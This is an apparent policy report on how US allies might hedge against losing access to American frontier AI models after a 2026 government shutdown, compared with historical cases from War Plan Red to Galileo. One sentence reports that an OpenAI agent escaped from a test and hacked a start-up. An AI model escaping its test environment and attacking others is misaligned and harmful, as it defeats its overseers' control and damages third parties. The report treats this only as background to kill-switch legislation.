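By then Washington was choosing some customers in advance. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Three weeks later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the partner lists for Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

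Allies have not had equal access. Only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September, although Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on 1 June, before the order, that Anthropic was about to admit the agency to Glasswing. ENISA then began testing Mythos 5 but did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the agency its latest model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

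The June order may not explain the whole delay, because ENISA and Anthropic were also negotiating terms. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one of those terms was how much access the company would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

The worry about the panopticon effect has some basis. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's service. Anthropic says it needs the records to investigate jailbreaks and will not train new models on them. It has also promised to tell the US government about malicious activity. An ally's security researchers, whose legitimate work can look like an attack, might reasonably wonder what a report to Washington would contain. However, neither the data retention nor the promise to report malicious activity is evidence that American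 officials have read an allied government's prompts.

Going into December 2026, allied customers could still buy the general models but had no assured right to the restricted ones. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November only for approved security and life-science organisations, according to a software directory listing, TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The listing directs everyone else to Fable or another general model. In October, Reiners wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's “Kill Switch” Fears* (2026) that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 summit in June, and that the EU had no guarantee of future access, even an informal one.

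### The argument for hedging

After the shutdown Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The argument that the June case gives allies reason to hedge has five premises:

1. The American government can stop foreigners from using an American model.
2. It can do so within hours.
3. When it first did so, allies had no exemption.
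4. It will do so again.
5. The loss would be serious.

The power exists in practice, even if its legal basis is uncertain. Anthropic obeyed within hours while disagreeing in public, and a shutdown of less than three weeks can end before a court decides whether using Fable is an export, though one might eventually rule that it is not. Few people need to agree to such an order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the June order had not gone through interagency review and had not required it, S&P Global (2026) reported. An ally therefore cannot count on its friends in the State Department or the Pentagon to know about the next order in advance.

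The June timetable settles the question of speed for models that the developer runs itself, though not for installed chips or downloaded weights.

In practice, the original order treated allied customers no worse than American ones. Americans lost both models the same evening as allies, and Fable came back for everyone on the same day. Allies had no exemption, though, and the first exemptions went to American institutions. The unequal treatment began with the approved list for Mythos, and the months that ENISA waited are better evidence of how allies are treated than the shutdown is.

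Whether the government will do it again is harder to judge. Lutnick explicitly left that possibility open in his letters. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked a start-up. Lawmakers proposed it to stop runaway models, but allied users would also lose access to a model if the government shut it down for safety. Export controls also still affect friendly countries in other ways. In November a new chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added licence requirements for Thailand, a treaty ally.

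Sudden withdrawals may become less common. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and officials who came to agree would have less reason to try. Anthropic has also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, so officials can raise objections before customers come to depend on one. But early review also makes it easier to keep a model from foreigners, so some allies never receiving a model is more likely than a repeat of June.

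The June case gives the least support to the claim that the loss would be serious, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. Still, Axios wrote that the suspension stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped midway. Some businesses may not have known they relied on Fable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told companies to look for internal tools that called the model indirectly, and warned particularly about software that automatically adopts the latest version.

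Losing access later could do more harm, because the models are improving quickly at both attack and defence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite tests from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that simulated a break-in at a company. The strongest publicly available models at first got almost nowhere, but a year and a half later their successors could complete more than half of the attack. The best closed models also remain well ahead of the best open ones. In a joint British and American assessment in July 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A defender left with the weaker model would probably miss flaws that an attacker with the stronger one could find. Even so, most successful intrusions exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords,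 which an agency can fix without a frontier model.

How much insurance this justifies depends on how often cut-offs happen and how long they last. If an ally thinks there is a one-in-five chance each year of another shutdown like June's, lasting 20 days, it would expect to lose an average of four days of access a year. That loss might justify a contract with a second developer and some practice at switching, though a second American developer would help only if the order named a single company, as June's did. The loss would not come close to justifying a national frontier model. An indefinite cut-off during a war would be far worse, but the June case is little evidence of how likely that is.

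### Whether kill-switch fears are overblown

Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, argues that Europeans have misread the episode. He calls the order a kneejerk response to an alleged jailbreak, for which export controls were the only tool the administration had. If the White House wanted to pressure its allies, he argues, it could do so with less damage to leading American companies. He adds that officials know cut-offs create competitors. In 2025 they relaxed controls on Nvidia chips for China because they feared handing the market to Huawei.

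Reiners also thinks the fear is itself harmful. It may push Europeans towards Chinese open-weight models just as they have begun to take the security risks of Chinese technology seriously, and it undermines Washington's plan for an allied AI industry built on American products. He blames Washington as well as Europe, saying that the US wants loyalty from its allies while reserving the right to use its dominance when convenient. He finds it understandable that the EU and Canada are exploring alternatives.

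The evidence from June mostly supports his reading of the motive. No published account of the letters includes a demand on an allied government. Coercion also works only if the target can earn its access back, and an order that shut out even Americans and Anthropic's own engineers gave allies no way to do that. The case of the South Korean company is a possible exception, since a government that withdraws a model over a partner's Chinese links is close to setting a condition for restoring access.

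There were also commercial costs. Anthropic was preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and the risk that the government could turn off its models at will created uncertainty about the offering, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Rozenshtein thought the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

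These costs help explain why the shutdown was short, but they are weaker evidence that there will not be another. They were just as foreseeable on 12 June and did not stop the order. They also do little to discourage selective refusals. Switching off a product with hundreds of millions of users is very expensive, but a developer loses almost nothing by leaving one foreign agency off an approved list.

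A cyber agency that loses access halfway through checking a power company's code is equally stuck whether American officials meant to punish it or never thought about it. Another CEPA commentary argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that the United States will find it difficult to persuade them that it is reliable.

In some respects, unreliability is harder to guard against than coercion. A coercive cut-off comes with a demand, so the ally can give in, and it may be able to deter the threat by withholding something the supplier needs. Neither option helps when the supplier's officials cut off access in a hurried response to a jailbreak, without considering allies. The ally can then rely only on a fallback or an exemption it arranged beforehand.

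The motive does affect how large that fallback should be. If Reiners is right, allies mainly face short outages of one company's models, and modest preparations will cover most of the harm. A government that expects coercion needs a fallback that can last for months without any American supplier, because a supplier state seeking a concession would try to block the easy substitutes. The shutdown is better evidence for the risk of short outages than for coercion. The approved lists that followed are a reason to take coercion seriously, because they let Washington refuse a single ally without cutting off everyone else.

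## Military planning against a friendly power

A contingency plan sets out what an organisation would do if a particular event occurred, what it would use and who would give the orders. Armed forces write such plans for many events they do not expect, including wars with friendly countries. An ally that prepares to lose its supplier's AI is doing similar work, and the military cases give some idea of what that work costs and how a partner reacts when it finds out.

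A government can plan for a war without intending to fight it, because the plan only sets out what to do if the war comes. Planning is also different from making a threat, since a threat must reach the other side to have any effect and most contingency plans are secret. Planning does not prove distrust either, because a general staff may plan against a friend simply because no other country could do as much damage. Orders, money and troop movements are better evidence of what a government fears.

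### Canada and the United States between the wars

Over the winter of 1920–21, Lieutenant-Colonel James Sutherland "Buster" Brown, the Canadian army's director of military operations and intelligence, drafted Defence Scheme No. 1, a plan for war with the United States, according to a Canadian officer's review of a biography of Brown (Godefroy, 2005). He was still working on the plan that spring, when he led a group of five senior officers on a drive through upstate New York. They wore business clothes, photographed bridges and canals, and bought maps at petrol stations. Legion Magazine's *Invasion plans* describes the 60-page report Brown wrote afterwards, and further trips to Vermont and Michigan.

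Britain and the United States were quarrelling over war debts, and Canada was likely to be the battlefield if they fought. Brown also thought that the Americans might want Canada's natural resources. If they were plainly preparing to invade, he planned for Canadian columns to strike first and seize Seattle, Minneapolis, Albany and other cities. The columns would then retreat, wrecking bridges and railways to buy time for British reinforcements. But Brown had not coordinated with London, and the British had no plan to send a large army because they thought Canada was impossible to defend against the United States.

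Senior army staff circulated the scheme but never finished it, according to *Canada's Post-War Defence Policy* (1960), a preliminary official history by the Army Headquarters Historical Section. In 1931 the chief of the general staff, Andrew McNaughton, concluded that diplomacy could increasingly deal with the danger of an American invasion and that the Empire's forces could not. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Brown, James Sutherland* dates the scheme's end to that year, although other accounts put it two or three years earlier. McNaughton had most of the papers burned in 1933.

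American officers were planning for the same war. They gave each possible opponent a colour, and Britain's was red. *War Plan Red*, by the historian John Major, begins the story in August 1920, when Washington told its military attaché in London to find out whether Britain was planning to fight. Serious work started in December 1925. An army spokesman said in 1928 that war with Britain "seems highly improbable in the near future", but he still thought it worth studying because only British sea power could carry an attack to both the American mainland and the country's overseas possessions, and Canada lay close to the industrial north-east. He did not claim that Britain wanted a war.

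The planners assumed that Britain would start the war to stop American companies from taking over its trade. The United States would respond by invading Canada. One army would take Montreal and Quebec, another force would cut the railway at Winnipeg, and 25,000 men would land at Halifax to keep British reinforcements out. The secretaries of war and the navy approved the plan in 1930 without taking it to the president or Congress.

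Much of what the planners learned was about their own side. The regular army had no more than 102,700 men in the continental United States. The fleet was in the Pacific, and would be badly delayed if British aircraft blocked the Panama Canal. In 1929 the head of military intelligence advised against the Halifax landing because the Royal Navy would get there first, and the planners in effect dropped it. Major finds that the plan was little more than a test of a mobilisation scheme for an army of 4.6 million, which proved far too ambitious. The army declared War Plan Red obsolete in October 1936. A senior naval planner later dismissed it as "largely useless work", but Admiral William Leahy, the head of the navy, thought some of its directives would suit any major war in the Atlantic.

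War Plan Red stayed secret until 1974, by which time its disclosure could hardly do any harm, so a leak in 1935 is a better test of whether disclosure harms relations. According to Legion Magazine, a congressional committee mistakenly published closed-door testimony by two generals about military airfields near the Canadian border, which the War Department had disguised as civilian airports. Canada protested, and President Franklin Roosevelt publicly promised to respect the treaties that kept the border disarmed. In 1940 the two countries set up a joint defence board, and its first plan covered what they would do if Britain were defeated. The leak evidently did little lasting harm, although a common enemy probably did more than Roosevelt's promise to bring the two armies together.

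### Britain and the French fleet, 1940

Britain attacked the French navy for a different reason. The British feared that Germany would seize their defeated ally's ships, not that France would turn on them. France, which had the second most powerful fleet in Europe, signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June 1940. The French naval commander, Admiral François Darlan, had assured London that the ships would remain French, but the War Cabinet did not think he could keep that promise, because Germany could break the armistice whenever it chose. British planners had begun work on an operation against the fleet in mid-June, before France signed.

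On 3 July 1940, British officers presented terms to Admiral Marcel Gensoul, who commanded the French ships at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria. Winston Churchill read the terms to the House of Commons the next day, and Hansard's *HC Deb 04 July 1940 vol 362 cc1043-51* (1940) records them. Gensoul could join the British and fight on, or sail to a British port with reduced crews, and in either case Britain would return the ships after the war or pay for any damage. He could also take them to the French West Indies, to be disarmed there or perhaps entrusted to the United States. If he refused all of this, he had six hours to sink the ships. Gensoul refused, and the British opened fire shortly before six in the evening, killing 1,297 French servicemen.

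Strategists call this asset denial, which means making something useless to whoever might seize it. In Hansard's *HC Deb 09 July 1940 vol 362 cc1087-92* (1940), the British government explained that it had moved against the new battleship *Richelieu* at Dakar to make sure Germany would not get the ship "in a condition in which she could be used against us". Disarming the ships in a distant harbour would therefore have been enough, without Britain owning or destroying them.

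Denial involved much less bloodshed where the British already had physical control. At Portsmouth and Plymouth, boarding parties took two battleships, eight destroyers and about 200 smaller craft, with one fatal scuffle aboard a submarine. At Alexandria, where a strong British fleet lay alongside the French squadron, the two sides negotiated a settlement without a battle.

The planning was secret, and the French crews in England learned of it when the boarding parties arrived. Churchill told the Commons that the whole Cabinet had agreed, but the Admiralty had opposed an attack, fearing that it might fail to disable the ships, bring France into the war against Britain and alienate the French colonies. France broke off diplomatic relations on 8 July, its aircraft bombed Gibraltar, and resentment lasted for years. The French public also heard harsher terms than Gensoul had received. A report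 in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy relays that the French press and official communiqués left out the West Indies option.

In November 1942, when German troops tried to seize the fleet at Toulon, the French crews sank their ships, as Darlan had ordered in 1940. Darlan had meant what he said, but in July 1940 Britain could neither check his word nor make Germany respect it, and it could not risk being wrong.

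### Greenland and Canada in 2026

Most of what outsiders know about Denmark's plan for Greenland comes from DR, the Danish public broadcaster. Fox News (2026) reports that DR saw a military operations order dated 13 January 2026 and spoke to 12 sources in Denmark, France and Germany. President Trump had been demanding control of the island, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. Denmark and its European allies already intended to send soldiers there during 2026, according to Babel's *Media* (2026), a summary of DR's findings. They moved faster after American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president on 3 January.

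Danish troops brought explosives to Greenland to destroy the runways at Nuuk and Kangerlussuaq so that American aircraft could not land. They also brought blood for treating casualties, and had orders to fight if attacked. French, German, Norwegian and Swedish soldiers joined them. Egger (2026) reports in *This is how seriously Denmark has prepared for Trump's Greenland attack* that nobody in Copenhagen thought this force could hold off the Americans. Thorsson (2026) writes in *Denmark, Europe planned for U.S. military confrontation over Greenland* that the force's purpose was to ensure that the United States could attack only by committing an openly hostile act against several allies at once. The sources of DR, Denmark's public broadcaster, had no firm intelligence of an American plan to attack.

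The visible troops could deter an invasion, but Washington did not know about the explosives, so they would have been useful only once a landing was under way. Blowing up the runways would also have kept out Denmark's own reinforcements.

Greenland and Denmark publicly described the deployment as an exercise. Naalakkersuisut (2026), the government of Greenland, said its purpose was to train for Arctic conditions and strengthen NATO's presence. Danish Defence's *Arctic Endurance continues throughout 2026* (2026) likewise described soldiers practising a range of skills. DR's sources, however, called the deployment a real operation. The public account may well have been true but incomplete, since troops can train while they wait. Denmark had consulted Paris and Berlin closely, but DR could not establish whether the allied soldiers would have fought Americans, and a senior German official said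 he was glad that nobody had had to find out.

Trump ruled out force on 21 January, two months before DR published its report. When the report appeared, a White House official said a Greenland agreement was still "being worked on" (Deseret News, 2026). Trump and the Danish and Greenlandic prime ministers signed it on 22 September, and the Danish parliament approved it by 109 votes to none in November. *Denmark hits back at Trump over "we got Greenland" claim* (Percival, 2026) quotes the Danish foreign minister as saying "a significant task of rebuilding" lay ahead. Trump's demands are a more obvious cause of the damage to relations than the explosives. The disclosure did not stop the two governments from reaching a deal, although it may have strained the talks.

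Canada's planning in 2026 seems to have been more modest. Its military modelled how it would respond to an American invasion, after Trump had spoken of the country as a possible 51st state. Such a model estimates how a conflict might go but does not by itself assign soldiers to fight it. Bloomberg's *Canada Military Has Modeled Hypothetical US Invasion* (2026) relays a Globe and Mail report in which unnamed government officials described tactics like those Afghan fighters used against Russian and later American-led forces. The officials stressed that they thought an invasion highly unlikely. The story became public on 20 January, when Trump's talk of annexation was already straining relations, so the effect of the disclosure is hard to separate from the effect of that talk.

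### When a plan is worth its cost

Planning on paper is an inexpensive precaution. Brown's reconnaissance took a few officers, a car and some film, and War Plan Red used staff whom the army was already paying. Acting on a plan costs far more, as it did when Denmark flew in troops, and a government can stop at planning if the danger seems remote.

A simple calculation shows why even an unlikely event may justify a plan. Let *p* be the chance that the event happens in a given year, *L* the loss that the plan would prevent, and *c* the yearly cost of planning. Let *q* be the chance that the partner finds out, and *D* the damage if it does. The plan is worth having if

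*pL* > *c* + *qD*.

Suppose a ministry spends €500,000 a year on a plan that would save €20 million in a cut-off. If discovery did no harm, the plan would pay for itself whenever the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeded 2.5 per cent. A one-in-ten chance that the supplier finds out and reacts in a way that costs €10 million would raise that threshold to 7.5 per cent. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how secrecy and diplomacy can matter more than the planning budget. The formula also leaves out the danger that an angry supplier might make a cut-off more likely.

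The damage from discovery seems to have been small in 1935 and 2026. Canada's protest ended with a presidential promise, and Denmark got its agreement. Both governments could present the disclosed preparations as defensive, and Denmark's reason for them was already public. Britain did lose its relations with France in 1940, but because it carried out its plan. These few cases are thin evidence of how a partner would react to a plan that embarrassed it more. American officials might have reacted very differently to Denmark's explosives if Trump had not already ruled out force.

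### From runways to data centres

The June 2026 shutdown is documented evidence that allies can suddenly lose a model. Everything beyond that is inference from the military cases.

A plan for the sudden loss of a model would list the public services that use it, rank them by importance, and name the official who orders a switch to an alternative. Writing the plan would probably teach a ministry as much about itself as War Plan Red taught the American army, because few large organisations know every place where their software relies on an outside model. The ministry would repeat Brown's mistake if it counted on a French developer or a Japanese data centre to step in but had not obtained their agreement beforehand.

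A government's plan for losing access to an ally's AI model need not be secret. The model might also disappear because of a technical failure or a cyberattack, so a government that fully trusted its supplier would want most of the same preparations. It can publish these as ordinary resilience planning, and the ally's learning of them would then do almost no harm. Only the parts that assume a hostile supplier, such as a list of American companies to retaliate against, would be awkward to explain.

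Data centres on an ally's soil raise the problem Britain faced with the French fleet in 1940. If an American company ran a frontier model in an allied country and a new government there moved close to China, American officials, who already worry about chips abroad reaching rivals, might want a plan. Their options would resemble those Britain gave Admiral Gensoul: carry on together under new safeguards, move the model out, hand the site to a trusted third party, or disable it. A company that can lock the machines remotely would already have control of them, as the British did of the French ships at Portsmouth. The host might have its own plan, closer to Denmark's, to wipe the weights and disable the chips before an invader could take the building.

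The comparison with the French fleet is imperfect in several ways. A battleship is in one harbour at a time, but copies of a model's weights may already exist elsewhere when the machines are disabled. France had also lost a war, and German troops occupied much of the country. A newly elected government has not been captured by an enemy, and a supplier that treated it as if it had been would alarm every other democratic ally. Remote lockout is bloodless and usually reversible, so officials might use it on weaker evidence than Churchill's Cabinet wanted before ordering an attack.

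Being found out could also harm a supplier more than it harmed Denmark. The Danes prepared to destroy runways in their own kingdom, whereas a hidden shut-off in a data centre that an ally had paid for would be a secret defect in a product, and every other buyer would have reason to look for one.

Timescales are also shorter in AI. War Plan Red estimated that Britain would need 60 days to land 148,000 reinforcements in Canada, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes to obey the June order. The plan lasted more than five years before the army declared it obsolete, but a plan that names a particular AI model as the substitute may need rewriting within months.

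The largest difference between these military plans and hedging over AI is that an ally is more likely to cut off access than to attack. Canada and the United States never fought the war that both had planned for, and American troops did not land in Greenland. Foreigners have already lost access to a frontier model once, and governments have withheld nuclear and satellite technology from their allies before.

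## Allies cut off from shared strategic technology

In 1946 Britain lost access to American nuclear weapons research that its own scientists had helped to start. Since then other allies have lost, or feared losing, access to missiles, satellite signals and fighter aircraft. Some built substitutes, and the costs of these and the supplier's reactions are fairly well documented.

### Britain and the McMahon Act

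In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in working out how to make a uranium bomb. Andrew Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Britain therefore showed little enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, did not want to depend on the Americans, writing that however much he trusted a neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers even for a pilot plant, while the American programme was growing fast and the Americans had become reluctant to collaborate.

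The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 restored Britain's access to the American atomic bomb project. The two governments pooled their work, and each promised not to use the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Britain also let the American president set the terms for any post-war commercial benefits. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after the war until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this second agreement.

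Congress ended the sharing in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. The act banned sharing nuclear information even with close allies, and the maximum penalty was death. The administration had not told Congress about the wartime agreements. In WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, a former chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority doubts that telling Congress would have made any difference, because so many Americans believed they had a secret they could keep.

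Britain also had a promise from President Truman, who had signed a memorandum in November 1945 calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee asked for help with a plutonium plant, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science.

On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, explains that the country could not afford it and that the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. A weapon would take about five years, so the government felt it could not wait to see whether American policy changed. Officials had begun planning for plutonium production in September 1945, so the McMahon Act of 1946 was not the only cause, but it removed the cheaper alternative of cooperating with the United States.

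Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. A 1946 arrangement split new ore equally between the two countries, and Britain's share piled up while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 Britain gave up most of the ore and its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return it got exchanges of information in nine areas, though Arneson concedes that the Americans interpreted these more narrowly than the British wanted. In 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Britain's atomic research centre, was exposed as a Soviet spy, which ended any remaining chance of a joint programme.

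Britain tested its bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States exploded a thermonuclear device, a far more powerful weapon, and in 1954 Churchill's government decided that Britain needed one too. Britain began testing them in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made Americans feel vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, wrote to President Eisenhower suggesting that they pool their efforts. Congress changed the law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed a new agreement the next day.

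The amended law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. The UK government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958) reproduces the agreement, whose preamble also uses the phrase "substantial progress". The Americans also sold Britain a complete submarine reactor and promised ten years of fuel. They transferred no finished weapons, and either side could end the exchange of information after ten years by giving a year's notice.

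The former chairman believed that having a bomb "made it very pointless, really, for the Americans to try and withhold information". That is plausible, and the new law turned the same reasoning into a condition for sharing. But the agreement came almost six years after the British test, and Sputnik explains that timing better than the bomb does. Britain also had useful knowledge to share. When experts from the two countries compared designs in 1958, the Americans called a recess, apparently surprised by how much the British knew. The British had kept up in basic science but were far behind in engineering.

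### Skybolt and Polaris

Britain then had warheads but needed a way to deliver them. It had spent about £60 million on its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, before dropping it as a weapon in 1960 in favour of Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch in flight. In return, the United States got a submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland.

In March 1962 President Kennedy told reporters that the United States would spend more than a billion dollars equipping its bombers with the Skybolt missile, as Macmillan later reminded Parliament (Hansard, *Skybolt*). By November Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had decided to cancel it. He told the press in early December and then flew to London to explain (The Harvard Crimson, *The Skybolt Affair*). British politicians talked of reprisals.

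Macmillan's government accused the Americans of using the cancellation to end Britain's independent deterrent, while Washington insisted that its reasons were technical and financial, according to *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation* (1995). The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), which records Kennedy and Macmillan's talks at Nassau, mostly supports the American account. McNamara put Skybolt's reliability at 20 to 30 per cent, and Kennedy said the United States would have gone ahead with it anyway if it had not had other missiles. Britain had no alternative, and Macmillan admitted that he had made an error of judgement and should have continued with Britain's own missile.

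Kennedy offered to split the remaining cost of the Skybolt missile, which would have left Britain to pay about $100 million. Macmillan declined because the Americans had just said publicly that the missile did not work well. Britain could also have finished it alone, but TIME's *The Scrap over Skybolt* estimated that this would mean raising income tax by about 30 per cent.

The two leaders settled on Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Under the agreement (American Presidency Project, *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*), the United States supplied the missiles and Britain built the submarines and warheads. Britain assigned the force to NATO but could use it independently if "supreme national interests" were at stake. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968.

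Britain could accept these terms because it already made warheads and had bought a submarine reactor design under the 1958 agreement. Its earlier spending had not protected it from losing Skybolt, but had left it able to use the replacement.

### France's independent force

France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *French Nuclear Program* (2017) notes that France developed its weapons independently while the United States enforced strict nuclear secrecy. Kennedy told Macmillan at Nassau that he had refused to help France because he thought doing so would increase pressure in West Germany for the same treatment.

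After Nassau the Americans also offered Polaris to France. Charles de Gaulle rejected it at a press conference on 14 January 1963, which Courrière (1963) reported for French radio in *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle*. France had neither submarines to launch the missiles nor thermonuclear warheads to put on them, and de Gaulle asked what a Polaris would be worth by the time it had both. He also argued that nobody, even in America, could say whether or when the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe now that Soviet weapons could reach American cities. According to TIME, he had told his ministers that France could not both accept Polaris and pursue its own programme.

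Britain came to hedge by building enough of its own nuclear technology to regain American nuclear cooperation, while France sought to build enough to do without it. Britain saved money and got better technology, but it relied for its missiles on the United States, which had already cancelled one. France kept control of its missile programme and paid for all of it. The two approaches differed less in the original plans, because British ministers in 1947 also wanted a bomb they could rely on if American cooperation never resumed.

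French independence was also less complete than de Gaulle claimed. *Unfit for purpose*, a study based on newly declassified documents, argues that the French force was neither independent nor credible until 1974 at the earliest. French planners first expected to attack alongside the United States and Britain, with France responsible for two of twenty Soviet cities. They calculated that attacking alone would take at least 316 bombers, but France deployed 36. These relied on 12 tankers bought from the United States for refuelling. Even after refuelling, by the study's calculation, a bomber had about 1,350 miles left to Moscow and fuel for at most 860.

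De Gaulle also described the force to one of his ministers as a "starter", meaning that a French strike might draw the United States into a war it would rather avoid. A weak force could perhaps do that, but it could not give France what the word "independent" suggested. The head of the scientific side of the French programme had warned him in 1959 that a few bombs risked creating a dangerous illusion of strength.

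Richelson (2006) found that American intelligence agencies put significant effort into watching the French programme until the mid-1970s.

In the 1960s the American government also blocked the sale of a large computer to the French weapons programme. This is the closest precedent for the present concern about AI chips. The refusal, together with the American company General Electric's purchase of France's main computer maker, led France to launch *Plan Calcul* in 1966 to create a national computer industry. However, the plan's main company merged with an American-controlled rival ten years later.

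By then Washington was reconsidering its policy of refusing to sell France advanced computers for nuclear weapons research. An American company wanted to sell France a CDC 7600, one of the most powerful computers of its day, for that purpose. Kissinger recommended an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He reasoned that a refusal might slow the French but would not stop them, and that they might get by with several weaker American machines they already owned. Denying France computers had become less useful to Washington once France had the bomb, even though the French computer industry had not replaced the American one.

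### Nuclear hedging by protected allies

Some allies acquired the means to make a nuclear bomb but never made one. Specialists usually use "nuclear hedging" to mean that a state keeps the reactors, fuel plants and engineers it would need to build a weapon fairly quickly if its protector's guarantee failed. Golov (2017), in *The Dark Side of Extended Deterrence*, argues that protected states continue to deter enemies themselves, and that how far they yield to their protector's pressure depends partly on the balance between its strength and their own.

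Japan is the usual example of nuclear hedging. It enriches uranium and owns roughly 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, although most of that is in Britain and France. Japanese governments say the plutonium is for future reactor fuel, which is a real purpose, but it would also shorten the path to a weapon. Japan's neighbours and its protector, the United States, need not be told this to take it into account.

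West Germany had strong reasons to want more control over nuclear weapons. In 1955 a NATO exercise simulated more than 300 atomic explosions, which would have killed an estimated 1.7 million Germans. West Germany discussed a joint nuclear project with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958, until de Gaulle returned to power and ended it.

The Americans responded partly by giving West Germany a role they could control. German crews operated aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads, while American soldiers guarded the warheads. This "dual control" was weak, and European forces could probably have launched some of the weapons without permission. Kennedy's administration began fitting warheads with electronic locks that opened only with a code from American commanders.

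The United States also tried to reassure its allies. At Nassau, George Ball, a senior State Department official, proposed a NATO missile force with crews from several countries, from which no government could withdraw its share. Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, replied that nobody wanted fifteen fingers on the trigger. The idea faded by the mid-1960s, and NATO instead set up a Nuclear Planning Group in which West Germany and other allies discussed how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969.

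American officials put more direct pressure on South Korea. President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division in 1971, and he arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The Ford administration warned him that the purchase endangered both American financing for a power reactor and the wider security relationship. He abandoned the purchase in early 1976. Taiwan gave up similar work under American pressure in the 1970s, then quietly resumed it. In 1988, after one of Taiwan's nuclear scientists defected, the United States got Taiwan to close the reactor involved.

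Pressure worked in these cases because the ally stood to lose more than it could gain. A South Korean bomb might eventually have replaced some American protection, but trying to build one put all of that protection at risk immediately. Reassurance also mattered, because an ally that gave up its weapons programme still had the fear that had led it to start one. In 2023, when South Korean politicians were again discussing a bomb, the United States agreed to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and Seoul restated its commitment not to build one.

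### GPS and Galileo

A Global Positioning System (GPS) receiver calculates its position by timing signals from at least four American satellites. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately added errors to the public signal, so civilian receivers could be wrong by as much as 100 metres while military ones stayed accurate.

The European Commission proposed Galileo, a separate system from GPS, in 1999. Europe went ahead even after President Clinton ended the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals, because the United States could still deny the signal in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make allies build a duplicate, since assurances are never fully credible. But the Commission also wanted European companies to have a share of a growing market, and might have backed Galileo for that reason alone.

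American officials objected that a second satellite navigation system alongside GPS was unnecessary, and later that it was dangerous. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to NATO defence ministers about the signals planned for Galileo, the European system. Europe intended to put its encrypted government service on frequencies that the United States had chosen for a new military GPS signal. American forces would then have been unable to jam Galileo on a battlefield without also jamming their own signal. Under an agreement in June 2004, Europe kept Galileo but changed its signals so that American forces could still jam it locally, and both sides promised to make their civilian services work together.

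Galileo's planners had hoped to start service in 2008, with private companies paying about two-thirds of deployment costs. The companies could not agree on who would bear the risk, and in 2007 the European Union took over the funding. Galileo began initial services in December 2016, by which time it had cost more than €10 billion. In July 2019 it failed for about six days. Europe had wanted Galileo so that it would not have to depend on GPS, but few people noticed the outage because most receivers that used Galileo also used GPS and could fall back on it.

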